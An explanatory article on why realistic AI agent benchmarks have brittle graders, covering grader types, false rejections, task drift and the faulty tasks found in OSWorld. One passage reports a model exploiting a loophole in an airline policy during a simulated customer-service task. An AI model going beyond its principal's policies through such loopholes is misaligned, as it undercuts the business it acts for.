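# Realism and Brittleness in Benchmark Grading

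## What do realism and brittleness mean in benchmark grading?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Until recently, the best-known benchmarks for language models consisted mostly of short questions. The model picked one of four letters or gave a number, and a program checked the reply against a stored answer. Leading models now get most such questions right, so the scores no longer separate them. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, recommends giving up at least one feature of these older benchmarks, such as easy grading. Many benchmark builders now test agents in real software. Agents are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser, a desktop or a terminal.

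Realism is how closely a benchmark's tasks, materials and surroundings match the work it represents. A grader, which turns an agent's attempt into a score, is brittle if it tends to give wrong verdicts when a solution, a reading of the instruction or the surroundings differ from what the grader's author expected. More realistic benchmarks often seem to have more brittle graders. After sorting through every task in one computer-use benchmark, Epoch AI concluded that such benchmarks are hard to make both realistic and rigorous. *Anchor* (2026), a paper on agents for business software, refers to a "realism-consistency-scale tradeoff".

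### The parts of an agent benchmark

Each task has an instruction that tells the agent what to do. The environment is everything the agent can see and change while it works: files, programs, websites, accounts, and sometimes simulated colleagues. The agent attempts the task, the grader gives a verdict on the attempt, and the score sums up the verdicts over all the tasks.

A grader can examine both the transcript and the outcome of an agent's attempt. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, defines the transcript as the full record of what the agent wrote and did, and the outcome as the state of the environment at the end. For example, a flight-booking agent's transcript may end with the agent telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

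Anthropic also recommends that every task come with a reference solution, an output known to pass. This proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer, though the grader may still reject other correct answers.

The same verdicts can produce quite different scores depending on how a benchmark combines them, and no method of combining them corrects a wrong verdict. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Benchmarks report both kinds of figure. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office and professional work, reports that some benchmarks also weight tasks by the time they take or the price they would fetch.

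### One office job in three versions

Suppose a small firm has overspent on travel and someone has to find out where the money went. A benchmark author could turn this job into a multiple-choice question. The model reads a table of travel costs and picks which of four departments spent the most in the third quarter. The grader only has to compare one letter with the author's answer, which won't change over time.

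In a more realistic version, the agent receives the spreadsheet itself and must add a sheet named Summary that gives each department's third-quarter total. The grader then has to open the file, find the sheet, compare the totals with the correct ones and confirm that the original figures are intact. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) describes a similar grader for a net-worth calculation. A script confirms that the output exists in the right place, recomputes the number from the inputs and rejects any extra text. The author of the travel task must also decide in advance whether the departments may appear in any order, whether a typed number is as good as a formula, and whether to accept an added grand total or "Sales team" in place of "Sales".

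In the most realistic version, the finance director has emailed to ask whether a rail pass would have been cheaper. The agent has to find the email, look up the price of the pass on the rail company's website and send back a short report. The grader needs the outgoing mail to check that the report reached the director and nobody else. It also needs the report's figures, the price of the pass on the day of the attempt, and a way to judge whether the recommendation follows from the figures. A good report might compare annual or monthly passes and run to half a page or two pages, so the grader can't check every good report against a single stored file. The price the author noted down may also be out of date by the time anyone runs the task.

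### Types of grader

An answer match compares the agent's final reply with stored text or a stored number. It suits the multiple-choice question and not much else in the travel job, though an author can loosen it to accept rounding, spelling variations or extra words.

Hidden tests run on the agent's code after it finishes, and the agent does not see them. SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from real bug reports, grades this way. If the travel job called for a program that totals expenses, hidden tests would feed the program several spreadsheets and check its totals. The agent can write the program in any way, but the tests cover only the cases their author thought of.

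A final-state check is a script that inspects files, databases or settings after the agent stops, and ignores the steps the agent took. In an elaborate version, *WorkWorlds* (2026) rebuilds an identical simulated company before each run, logs every change the agent makes to the company's record systems, and replays the log afterwards to check whether the company ended in the correct state.

Final-state checks make results easy to reproduce, but, as *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) points out, they reveal little about partial progress. Checkpoints measure that progress by splitting a long task into separately scored conditions. In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which simulates a company, each checkpoint is worth points and has its own program, which may examine files, internal websites, messages to colleagues or the record of the agent's actions. For the travel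 report, one checkpoint might cover the total and another the recipient. A script that looks for signs of an intermediate step can miss it if the agent took it in an unusual way. The wealth-management benchmark reduces this problem for some tasks by also giving the agent credit for reading the inputs if the final file is right, even when the expected keyword is missing from the record.

A model judge is a language model that grades work, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Its verdict depends on what it can read. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares several designs. In one, the judge reads the whole record of the agent's actions but has no access to the files the agent produced. In another, it reads the changes to those files and the text that a separate service extracts from them. Either judge might miss a chart that came out blank. Judges also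 disagree with each other. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) had three models compare AI-made documents and other work products with an expert's versions, and each pair of models gave the same verdict in 72% to 77% of cases.

A human reviewer can read the travel report much as the finance director would. Anthropic considers expert review the gold standard, but slow and expensive. It advises using scripts where possible, model judges where necessary, and human reviewers sparingly, to check the other two.

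### Wrong verdicts and broken tasks

A false rejection is a correct attempt that the grader marks as failed. Suppose the script that grades the Summary sheet reads the Sales total from cell B2. An agent that lists the departments alphabetically puts Engineering in that cell and fails even though every figure is right. A false acceptance is a wrong or incomplete attempt that the grader marks as passed. If the script looks only for the Sales total, an agent that leaves out every other department passes.

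A broken task is one that no grader can score fairly, because the task is impossible, contradictory or out of date, or because the environment prevents it from being completed. For example, the supplied spreadsheet might lack the September rows that the reference solution counts. A broken task makes the grade for every attempt unreliable, while a false rejection affects only one attempt.

The vocabulary is not settled. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls a false rejection an "evaluator false negative" and labels attempts "unclear" when the surviving record is not enough to judge them. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comment on which terms the field should standardise.

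The word "brittle" comes from software testing. *Software Engineering at Google* calls a test brittle if it fails after an unrelated change to a program that introduced no real bug. One of its examples is a test that checks whether a program made a particular database call to save a record. The test fails if an engineer switches to an equivalent call, and it passes even if a bug deletes the record a moment later. Reading the record back from the database avoids both mistakes. The problem is harder for benchmark graders because an ordinary test checks one program that changes now and then, while a benchmark grader has to check a new solution in every attempt.

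A grader is brittle when it enforces requirements that are not in the instruction. Strictness alone does not make it brittle. If the instruction specifies totals to two decimal places and the agent rounds to whole pounds, the agent has failed.

Some verdicts are wrong from the start. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) finds that the root cause is authors building graders from their own solution instead of from the instruction. Anthropic reports a case from the benchmark CORE-Bench, where the grader expected 96.124991… and penalised the answer 96.12. Writing a second grader to the same specification does not necessarily expose such errors. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a second scorer agreed with the first on whether each attempt had reached its goal, but the paper does not rule out that both rest on the same misreading of a task.

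Other verdicts are right at release but become wrong through drift, a later change in websites, software or data that alters a task or breaks its grader. For example, if the rail company redesigns its site, a script that looks for the price at a fixed place on the page may find nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use. Careful review before release can catch only errors that are already present.

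### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues set out two conditions for trusting a result. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark targets. Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict matches real success, so that the grader passes the successful attempts and no others. Together they form a chain:

ability ⇔ success ⇔ pass

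If both links hold, the grade shows whether the agent has the ability. Task validity fails when an able agent may fail because the September rows are missing, or when an agent without the ability may succeed by guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options. False rejections and false acceptances are failures of outcome validity. The chain is an ideal, since even a capable agent sometimes makes mistakes, but it helps to locate a fault. When Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist based on these conditions to ten popular agent benchmarks, they found task validity problems in seven and outcome validity problems in seven.

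Task validity and outcome validity also call for different evidence. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse and visualise scientific data, argues for task validity by mapping every task to an ability on a list, and for outcome validity by comparing its model judge with human graders. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) defines validity differently, calling a task "valid" if a program can check it and an agent can reach its reference end state by following the instruction.

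Neither condition requires realism. The multiple-choice question has very high outcome validity, because comparing two letters almost never goes wrong, and apart from guessing, it may be a fair test of reading a table. But the result is little evidence of whether a model could handle the finance director's email.

### Realism of task, environment and grading standard

Realism has several parts, and a benchmark can be lifelike in one and artificial in another. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing AI products, warns that a benchmark's tasks, simulated users, tools and success criteria may not match those of the product a company wants to assess.

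A task is realistic if people do that work in that form. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) admits only workflows that match professional practice, including the choice of software. In its example, architects turning a flat drawing into a 3D model would typically use SolidWorks or Rhino, not AutoCAD. Its rules list verifiability as a separate requirement, so an authentic task can still be unsuitable if nobody can check the result.

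Realism of the environment is how closely the agent's surroundings resemble real ones. *GDPval* (2025) uses tasks from real occupations, but each one arrives as a prompt with reference files, and the agent has no inbox to search and no colleague to ask. TheAgentCompany supplies those surroundings, but *Anchor* reports that its 175 tasks took roughly 3,000 person-hours to create, or about 17 hours a task. Raters distinguished realism of the environment from realism of the task in *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that agents act on, giving the environments an average of 4.50 and the tasks 4.23.

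A grading standard is realistic if the grader judges the work as its recipient would. The finance director would not send back a correct summary because Engineering came before Sales, so the script that reads cell B2 applies an unrealistic standard, even if the office in the task is lifelike. A standard can also be realistic when the task needs no lifelike setting, as with math olympiad problems. Epoch AI notes that the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' work.

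## Why is a realistic task harder to grade correctly?

A finance director can read a report on travel costs and tell whether it answers the question. A benchmark author has to write down the rule for that judgement before any agent has produced a report, so they must predict what good work will look like and what might go wrong along the way. They have much more to predict for work in real software than for a short question with one answer.

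### The test-oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before AI benchmarks existed. They use "oracle" to mean any procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued that a complete oracle is rarely practical and may not exist. People often write a program because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare its output with, and checking the output can be as hard as producing it.

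Weyuker observed that testers manage with partial oracles. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives multiplication as an example. Someone who doesn't know what 1.465732 × 2.74312 equals can still reject an answer of 7,000,000, but might accept 4.12, even though the right answer is about 4.02.

Some tasks avoid this problem because they are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Anthropic gives the example of BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require a long web search but have answers that are easy to verify. To check the rail pass recommendation, however, a grader has to work through the same journeys and prices as the agent.

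Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define two properties that an ideal oracle would have. It is sound if everything it passes is correct, and complete if it passes everything that is correct:

sound: pass ⇒ correct

complete: correct ⇒ pass

Outcome validity requires a grader to be both sound, so that it accepts no incorrect results, and complete, so that it rejects no correct ones. According to the survey, an oracle cannot in general be both, unless one holds that correctness is whatever a human judge decides. The survey also finds that researchers have made far more progress in generating test inputs automatically than in judging the results. Where no automatic oracle is adequate, testers rely on a person who knows the field's informal expectations and norms. Realistic tasks depend heavily on such expectations.

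### More acceptable results than the author foresaw

The Summary sheet in the travel job has only one correct set of totals, but 192 versions of the sheet would be acceptable. The four departments can appear in 24 orders, and the choices about formulas, a grand total and the name "Sales team" each double the count (24 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192). A script that compares the whole sheet with the reference solution would reject 191 of these versions.

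In more open work, the task's author can't list every correct answer. Suppose an agent has to book an hour this week when four managers are free. The author finds in their calendars that all four are free on Tuesday at two, and writes a script that checks for a meeting then. The managers are also free on Thursday at nine, but an agent that books that hour fails. A better script would accept any hour when all four calendars are free. It would still fail an agent that books a Wednesday hour after reading an email that cancels the only conflicting appointment.

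More capable agents are more likely to find solutions that a task's author missed. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. An airline might object to the loophole, so it isn't obvious that a revised grader should accept the solution.

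### Instructions that leave things open

People who work together can make short requests because they share a lot of background. Suppose a manager asks an agent to "tidy up the client list", which contains both an Ann Reid and an Ann Reid-Cole at the same address. The benchmark author assumes they are the same person and writes a script that checks for 211 rows. An agent that keeps both entries and asks the manager about them leaves 212 rows and fails, even though many managers would prefer that.

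Two Epoch AI reviewers who went through OSWorld disagreed about a task that asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on several slides. The instruction could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box was part of a group. One reviewer considered the instruction fatally ambiguous. The other made a best guess, which matched the reference solution. Epoch AI noticed that people who knew the conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to find such instructions hopelessly ambiguous. The grade therefore depends partly on familiarity with those conventions, which is useful but different from operating the software.

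Epoch AI estimates that ambiguity affects at most 28% of OSWorld tasks, because the human testers in the original study completed 72% of the tasks. The true share could be higher, since a tester who guesses correctly can complete an ambiguous task.

Task writers can remove ambiguity by adding detail to the instruction. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that required a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked for it in only one place. Naming the location makes such a task fair without changing the work. But if the writer of the client-list task specifies what to do about Ann Reid, the agent no longer has to make the decision that made the job realistic.

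### Evidence the grader cannot see

Suppose an agent has to find out from the warehouse whether a delivery has arrived, and enter "yes" or "no" in a spreadsheet. The delivery has arrived and the agent enters "yes". A script that reads only the spreadsheet can't distinguish an agent that asked from one that guessed. The task's author might add a rule that the agent must have messaged the warehouse. But that rule would fail an agent that found the signed delivery note in a shared folder, although the note is better evidence than a chat message.

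A grader can also change the evidence by inspecting it. The essay on teaching software testing describes a tester who runs diagnostic commands on a printer to find out what state a test has left it in. Each command changes that state, so the next one no longer examines the printer exactly as the test left it. The same problem arises when a benchmark grader opens a spreadsheet to read it and the program recalculates the formulas.

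In other cases the evidence is available, but a script can't evaluate it. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, points out that software documentation is mostly free text, so it is hard to write a test for its quality. A script can confirm that the file exists and mentions each function, but a file that describes every function incorrectly would pass both checks.

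### Unwanted side effects

Suppose an agent has to correct one customer's address. It loads an old copy of the customer table with the new address added, which wipes out a week of changes to everyone else's records. The grading script checks only that one address, which is correct, so the attempt passes.

The essay on teaching software testing lists what a tester would have to check besides the result after a program adds 2 and 2, such as whether the program took ten hours, corrupted the computer's memory, deleted a file or sent an unauthorised email. The essay credits Doug Hoffman, a specialist in test automation, with the general argument that nobody can fully specify the state of a system before or after a test, so every automated test will sometimes pass bad behaviour and sometimes fail good behaviour. A realistic environment makes grading harder still, because each extra program, account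 or shared folder is another place where an agent can do damage.

Zhu and colleagues advise authors to check the parts of the environment that the task should leave alone as well as the parts it should change. This would catch the lost customer records. But if the author also forbids every other change, a valid correction may fail because the database recorded when it was made. The author has to sort harmless changes from harmful ones in advance, and the software may make dozens of small changes on its own.

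### Outside websites, dates and software versions

Suppose an author writes a task that asks for the cheapest train to Leeds next Friday, and stores the fare as the correct answer. A week later, "next Friday" is a different day with different fares. In another task, an update might make the spreadsheet program store dates in a new format that the grading script can't read. In both cases, the grade can change even though the agent does the same thing as before.

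Conditions outside the system being tested can also distort the result of a single test. The essay on teaching software testing describes an automated test that requires a network printer to print a page within a minute. Another computer has just sent the printer a long document, so the page comes out late and the test records a failure even though the printer worked correctly.

A simple calculation illustrates how drift adds up. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's 361 tasks rely on live data from the internet, including a hotel search whose script depends on the exact layout of a TripAdvisor page. Take 36 such tasks, and assume for the sake of the example that a quarter of those still working break each year. After t years, the number lost is

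36 × (1 − 0.75^t)

The benchmark loses 9 tasks in the first year and about 7 in the second. The total of about 16 is more than 4% of all 361 tasks. After five years, about 27 of the 36 no longer work. The yearly rate is invented, and real failures would probably come in bursts, since redesigning a site can break every task that uses it.

Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when the benchmark is released and telling the agent which software versions to use. This prevents later changes from breaking the grader, but it makes the task less realistic because an office worker's environment keeps changing.

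### Many conditions that must all hold

Long tasks need many checks, and each one is another chance to reject good work. Suppose a grader applies k checks and an attempt has to pass them all. If each check wrongly rejects a valid result with probability e, and the errors are independent, a valid result passes with probability

(1 − e)^k

If each check has an error rate of 1%, a valid result passes all 5 checks about 95% of the time, but all 27 checks only about 76% of the time. A count of 27 is realistic, since Snorkel AI's page on *OSWorld 2.0*, the successor to OSWorld, reports an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. The error rates in the table are illustrative and do not come from any benchmark.

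| Number of checks | 1% error per check | 2% error per check | 5% error per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 27 | 76% | 58% | 25% |

To pass 95% of valid results with 27 checks, an author would have to reduce each check's rate of wrong rejections to about 0.2%.

The errors of real checks are rarely independent. If an agent saves its report under an unexpected name, every check that opens the report fails at once. Shared causes like this concentrate the errors in fewer attempts, so more valid results pass. If all 27 checks always failed together, 99% of valid results would pass. If no two checks ever failed on the same attempt, 73% would pass. The formula's 76% is therefore close to the worst case for a 1% error rate.

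The errors may also be in the task rather than the attempt. An average error rate of 1% could mean that one check in a hundred is faulty and rejects every valid result. In that case, about 24% of tasks with 27 checks would contain at least one faulty check, and no agent could pass those tasks with correct work, even on repeated runs.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, applies similar arithmetic to a whole evaluation, from generating the tasks through simulating the users to judging the results. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of what the benchmark is meant to measure, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% remains. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and it too assumes that the stages are independent. Here the true loss can be greater if they aren't, because models from one company that do several of the jobs may share biases that the estimates for the separate stages miss.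 Real figures for the judging stage are hard to find. Three of the four benchmarks that Caban examined grade with a single fixed rule, so there is no second grader to compare it with, and nobody had published a comparison between the fourth's model judge and human graders.

Partial credit reduces the effect of multiplication. If each of the 27 checks is worth the same number of points, a valid result earns 99% of them on average, however many checks there are and whether or not their errors are independent. But unfinished work earns points too. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting scores 77.67% with partial credit and 44.33% when every condition must hold. The gap includes unfinished work and correct work that the checks rejected, and the two scores alone aren't enough to separate them.

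An author could instead require a minimum number of successful checks, such as 25 out of 27. If each check independently fails a valid result 1% of the time, more than 99% of valid results would pass. But a travel report with the wrong total that was sent to the wrong person would also pass if it met the other 25 conditions.

### Strict checks and lenient checks

A threshold of 25 produces fewer false rejections than a threshold of 27, but more false acceptances. The same trade-off occurs within a single check. In one OSWorld task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user asks to zoom out a little. The script accepts any lower zoom level, so, as Epoch AI points out, it would pass an agent that shrinks the sheet to an impractical 10%. The author could set a stricter limit, but some users would disagree with any choice. Accepting only levels between 100% and 250%, for example, would rule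 out 10% but also fail an agent that chose 90%, which might suit a user with a large screen.

Epoch AI found the opposite mistake in a car-rental task. The instruction gives only the days of pick-up and return, but the grader also requires both times to be noon. An agent that searches for 10 a.m. fails even though it has done what the user asked. Removing the noon requirement would correct this, but the grader would then also accept a pick-up at 3 a.m., when the rental desk may be closed.

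Matching text involves the same choice. If the correct answer is "Paris", a script that requires the whole reply to match will reject "The answer is Paris", while one that looks for the word anywhere will accept "It is not Paris". Zhu and colleagues report that faults in text matching raised agents' measured performance on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, by 5.2%, while earlier research found that unstated assumptions about answer formats had lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

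An author can reduce both kinds of error at once only by measuring something closer to what the user wants. For the meeting task, a script that checks the booking against everyone's calendar is better than any list of approved times, because it accepts times the author never considered and still rejects clashes. Such checks take longer to write, and nobody knows how to script a check for some requirements, such as whether a recommendation is sensible.

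Where both errors remain, the better choice depends on how people will use the score. False acceptances are worse for a company that wants to let an agent make payments, while false rejections are worse for researchers who want early warning of a dangerous ability, because they make an agent look less capable than it is.

### How easy grading narrows a benchmark

Authors can avoid many of these problems by choosing tasks that are easy to grade, but then the benchmark covers less of the work it is meant to represent. METR acknowledges this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. According to the paper, code scores every task automatically, which restricts the format of solutions and tends to make the tasks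 less open-ended, with less need for value judgements. The environments also mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them, and few tasks punish a single mistake.

METR has since enlarged its task collection but kept this form. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the current 228 tasks as sets of instructions, each with an automated function that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that the tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and measures of success that no algorithm can apply.

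The restriction affects the results. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness", or how many features of real work they had, such as a changing environment, and agents did worse on the messier ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model in the 2025 data succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. METR replies, in effect, that performance on messier tasks rose at a similar rate. Both findings can be true, because clean tasks may give a fair picture of the speed of progress while exaggerating what an agent can do in an office today.

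Selecting work that already has tests can also bias a sample. For its *Research Update*, METR used 18 real programming jobs whose original authors had written tests, and warned that such jobs may be more clearly defined than most. Even for these jobs, the tests missed much of what the projects required. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but when METR reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, none was ready to use without changes.

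Training may widen the gap between how well models do gradable work and how well they do other work. Developers train models by rewarding attempts that a program scores as correct, so they can use any task with an automatic grader. Discussing the limits of its method, METR (2026) argues that models may therefore be unusually good at such tasks. To avoid overestimating models' abilities, a benchmark author would have to build gradable tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which METR considers hard.

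A narrow format does not guarantee correct grading either. When METR revised its collection in January 2026, it changed or removed some of its existing tasks. METR (2026) lists confusing descriptions and errors in the scoring functions among the usual reasons.

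## What goes wrong when the task is to operate a computer?

Computer-use benchmarks test agents on everyday desktop tasks, such as changing a setting, editing a slide or finding a rental car. OSWorld is the most useful one to study because its code is public, many companies run it, and outsiders have examined its tasks one by one. The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released it with several partners in April 2024. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and use ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the image editor GIMP and the LibreOffice office suite. Most of the tasks are small, and *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that human testers needed a median of just under two minutes per task.

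### How OSWorld runs and grades a task

OSWorld runs each task inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the real machine is unharmed, and the researchers can restore the virtual one from a snapshot, a saved copy of its state. Each task has a configuration file that specifies the snapshot, the set-up steps, the instruction and the grading method.

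The *OSWorld Setup Tutorial* shows a slightly simplified version of one of these files. The set-up script loads a snapshot for LibreOffice Writer, a word processor, and downloads a recruiter's telephone script to the desktop. The agent then receives the instruction, "Please help me remove all highlighted words."

From here the agent works in a loop. It gets a screenshot, sometimes with a text list of the buttons and menus on screen, and replies with a mouse or keyboard action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The virtual machine carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or when it runs out of steps. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, typically because the user wants a feature the program lacks. An agent passes these tasks by recognising that they are impossible.

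After the agent stops, OSWorld runs any closing steps that the grader needs, such as saving a file. In the tutorial's example, the only closing step brings the document's window to the front. One function then copies the agent's document out of the virtual machine, and another downloads the reference document. A third function grades the task by comparing the two documents, and returns 0 if they don't match. If they match, it searches the agent's document for text on a background of one exact shade of yellow, and returns 1 only if it finds none.

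Even this short script can go wrong in several ways. "Remove all highlighted words" could mean deleting the words or clearing the highlighting. The reference document contains only one of these results, so an agent that chose the other would fail. The script reads one file in one place, so it would also fail an agent that saves the cleaned document under a new name or makes the right edits without saving them. The colour search is instead too lenient, because it would miss text still highlighted in green.

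OSWorld needs many of these scripts because every program stores its data differently. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions for its 369 tasks, whereas WebArena, which covers only websites, has five for 812. To check whether an agent has deleted Amazon's cookies, for example, a function has to retrieve the cookie data from Chrome. For some Thunderbird checks, they first had to work out how the program encrypts account details. If the correct answer changes over time, as a paper's citation count does, the grader looks up the current figure when it grades the attempt.

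Some earlier benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a recorded human demonstration, so they penalised agents that took a different route. OSWorld avoids this by checking the final state and accepting any route to the expected result, but someone still has to specify that result correctly.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In the original 2024 tests, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks, while the human testers completed 72.36%. By July 2025 the best system had reached 60.76%, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which announced a repaired version of the benchmark. On 7 August 2026, an agent from Intelligence Indeed ranked first with 90.2% on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the company's copy of the official results. Claude Fable 5 followed with 86.0%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%.

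Agents have clearly improved a great deal, but the figures are not strictly comparable. The 2024 agents had 15 steps per task, while the leading entries now have up to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. The leading agent can also run code, in addition to clicking and typing. Its 90.2% is only roughly comparable with the human score of 72.36%, because the human testers were students who hadn't used the software before and who worked on the tasks before they were repaired.

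Developers have since begun to report results on the harder OSWorld 2.0, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 72.6% on it. The older benchmark is still better documented, and much of what people know about faulty grading in computer use comes from it.

### What Epoch AI found in the tasks

Epoch AI reviewed a version of OSWorld that already included the July 2025 repairs. One author inspected every task and recorded whether it had a serious error, whether an agent could complete it in a terminal (a window for typed commands), and whether scripts could replace much of the clicking. The other author gave a second opinion on a random sample, and Epoch AI based most of its percentages on how often the two agreed. These percentages are careful estimates, but many tasks had only one reviewer.

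About 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36, had errors serious enough to make them invalid. Epoch AI considers this an ordinary rate for an AI benchmark. In some cases the stored answer was wrong. One task asks the agent to export a table, calculate the "medium price" (presumably the median) after filling gaps with the average, and save the result in a text file. The reference file contains 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. An agent that calculates the price correctly therefore fails, and more flexible number matching wouldn't help because the values themselves differ.

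The car-rental check discussed earlier requires pick-up and return at noon, which the task doesn't state, so passing depends partly on luck. An agent might pass only because the rental site defaults to noon and the agent doesn't change it.

An agent can also pass the lenient spreadsheet zoom check with a badly aimed click. Epoch AI found that clicking a particular spot on the zoom bar could shrink the sheet drastically.

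Some instructions don't ask the agent to do anything. In one, a user complains that Chrome opens funbrain.com at every launch and asks, "What should I do?" An agent could reasonably respond by explaining which setting to change, but it would fail the task because the grader checks the state of the computer. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" of films that Epoch AI could not identify.

The text-box instruction that the two reviewers disagreed about is harder to classify. The reference solution aligns the text without moving the box, and when several boxes form a group, it changes only the top one. An agent could follow any other reading of the instruction perfectly and still fail.

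This example also shows a limit of the 10% figure. If Epoch AI counted an error only when both reviewers saw one, the figure excludes any task that only one of them considered hopelessly ambiguous. The review describes many more tasks as moderately ambiguous, and in some of them guessing what the user meant seemed by far the hardest part.

Roughly 10% of the tasks rely on live web data. Of the checks Epoch AI describes for these tasks, the most fragile is the one for the TripAdvisor hotel search. The script locates items by their exact position in the page's code. If TripAdvisor inserts a new section higher up, the script looks in the wrong place and may fail an agent that has the right hotel on the screen. Other web tasks are less fragile, though many depend on a particular web address continuing to work.

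### Tasks that need little clicking

Around 15% of OSWorld's tasks can be completed using only a terminal. Some of these tasks are specifically about the command line, as when a user asks for help using it to close a frozen program. Others can also be done through the graphical interface. For example, an agent can add an extension to the code editor VS Code through the menus or with a single command.

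In a further 30% of tasks, an agent can use scripts for much of the work that a person would do with a mouse. One task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value of the cell above. A person would click and drag, but a model can edit the file directly with a few lines of Python. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two spreadsheet packages in a task to collect contact details from several documents into a table.

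The agent should pass in these cases because the user gets the result they wanted. But nearly half of the tasks reveal little about whether an agent can navigate a graphical interface, and a higher score may mainly reflect better programming. Requiring mouse clicks would make the grader reject quick solutions that most employers would be happy with.

A final-state check also doesn't show where an unsuccessful agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and had model judges decide which ones each agent achieved, drawing on more than 67,000 human annotations. The step-by-step results exposed misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The gap doesn't measure how often OSWorld accepts work it should reject, because an agent can skip a subgoal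 that someone else thought necessary and still deliver what the user asked for.

### Faults that users reported

Before OSWorld's release, each task was tried by two people who had not written it, and the team ran four rounds of checks. Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users still reported about 300 issues. XLANG Lab's account of these issues includes many kinds of fault that a reviewer could not find by reading the tasks.

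Many of the faults came from changes to websites. Speedtest.net removed the button for exporting results as a file, so one task required something different from what its author intended. Apple changed the web addresses of its product comparison page, and airlines rearranged their search forms. Some car-rental pages began to load their contents only as the visitor scrolled, so a script reading the page might miss the content it needed.

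Other sites blocked the agent. Google's search page and several shops displayed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors away. The car-rental company Budget introduced CAPTCHAs after OSWorld had included a task on its site. The basketball site NBA.com blocked visitors from certain places, and connections to the games shop Steam timed out. If an agent can't get past such a barrier, the grader correctly records that the task wasn't completed, but the result doesn't measure the agent's ability. The result may also depend on the country or network the researchers use, so two laboratories could get different scores for the same agent.

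Booking tasks went out of date. An instruction to reserve a place within a certain period can become impossible to carry out once everything is full or the season ends. XLANG Lab extended one booking period from four months to at least eight, and replaced a campsite area that no longer had vacancies. An agent may then search carefully and report truthfully that nothing is free, yet fail because the grader requires a reservation.

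Some tasks went wrong before the agent had done anything. In one, the user wants to insert a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document. To put the cursor on the ninth line, the set-up script opens the document and presses the down arrow eight times in less than a tenth of a second. If LibreOffice Writer is still loading, the key presses have no effect. The agent then inserts the screenshot at the cursor, as asked, and the grader marks the position as wrong.

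Faults of this kind depend on the speed of the computer. When XLANG Lab moved OSWorld to Amazon's cloud service, LibreOffice at first took a minute to open. Faster machines could therefore produce better scores, which the lab describes as seemingly absurd. Missing fonts could also alter a document's formatting. OSWorld kept its starting documents and reference solutions on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked everyone's downloads when too many people requested the files. This became more likely as the benchmark grew more popular.

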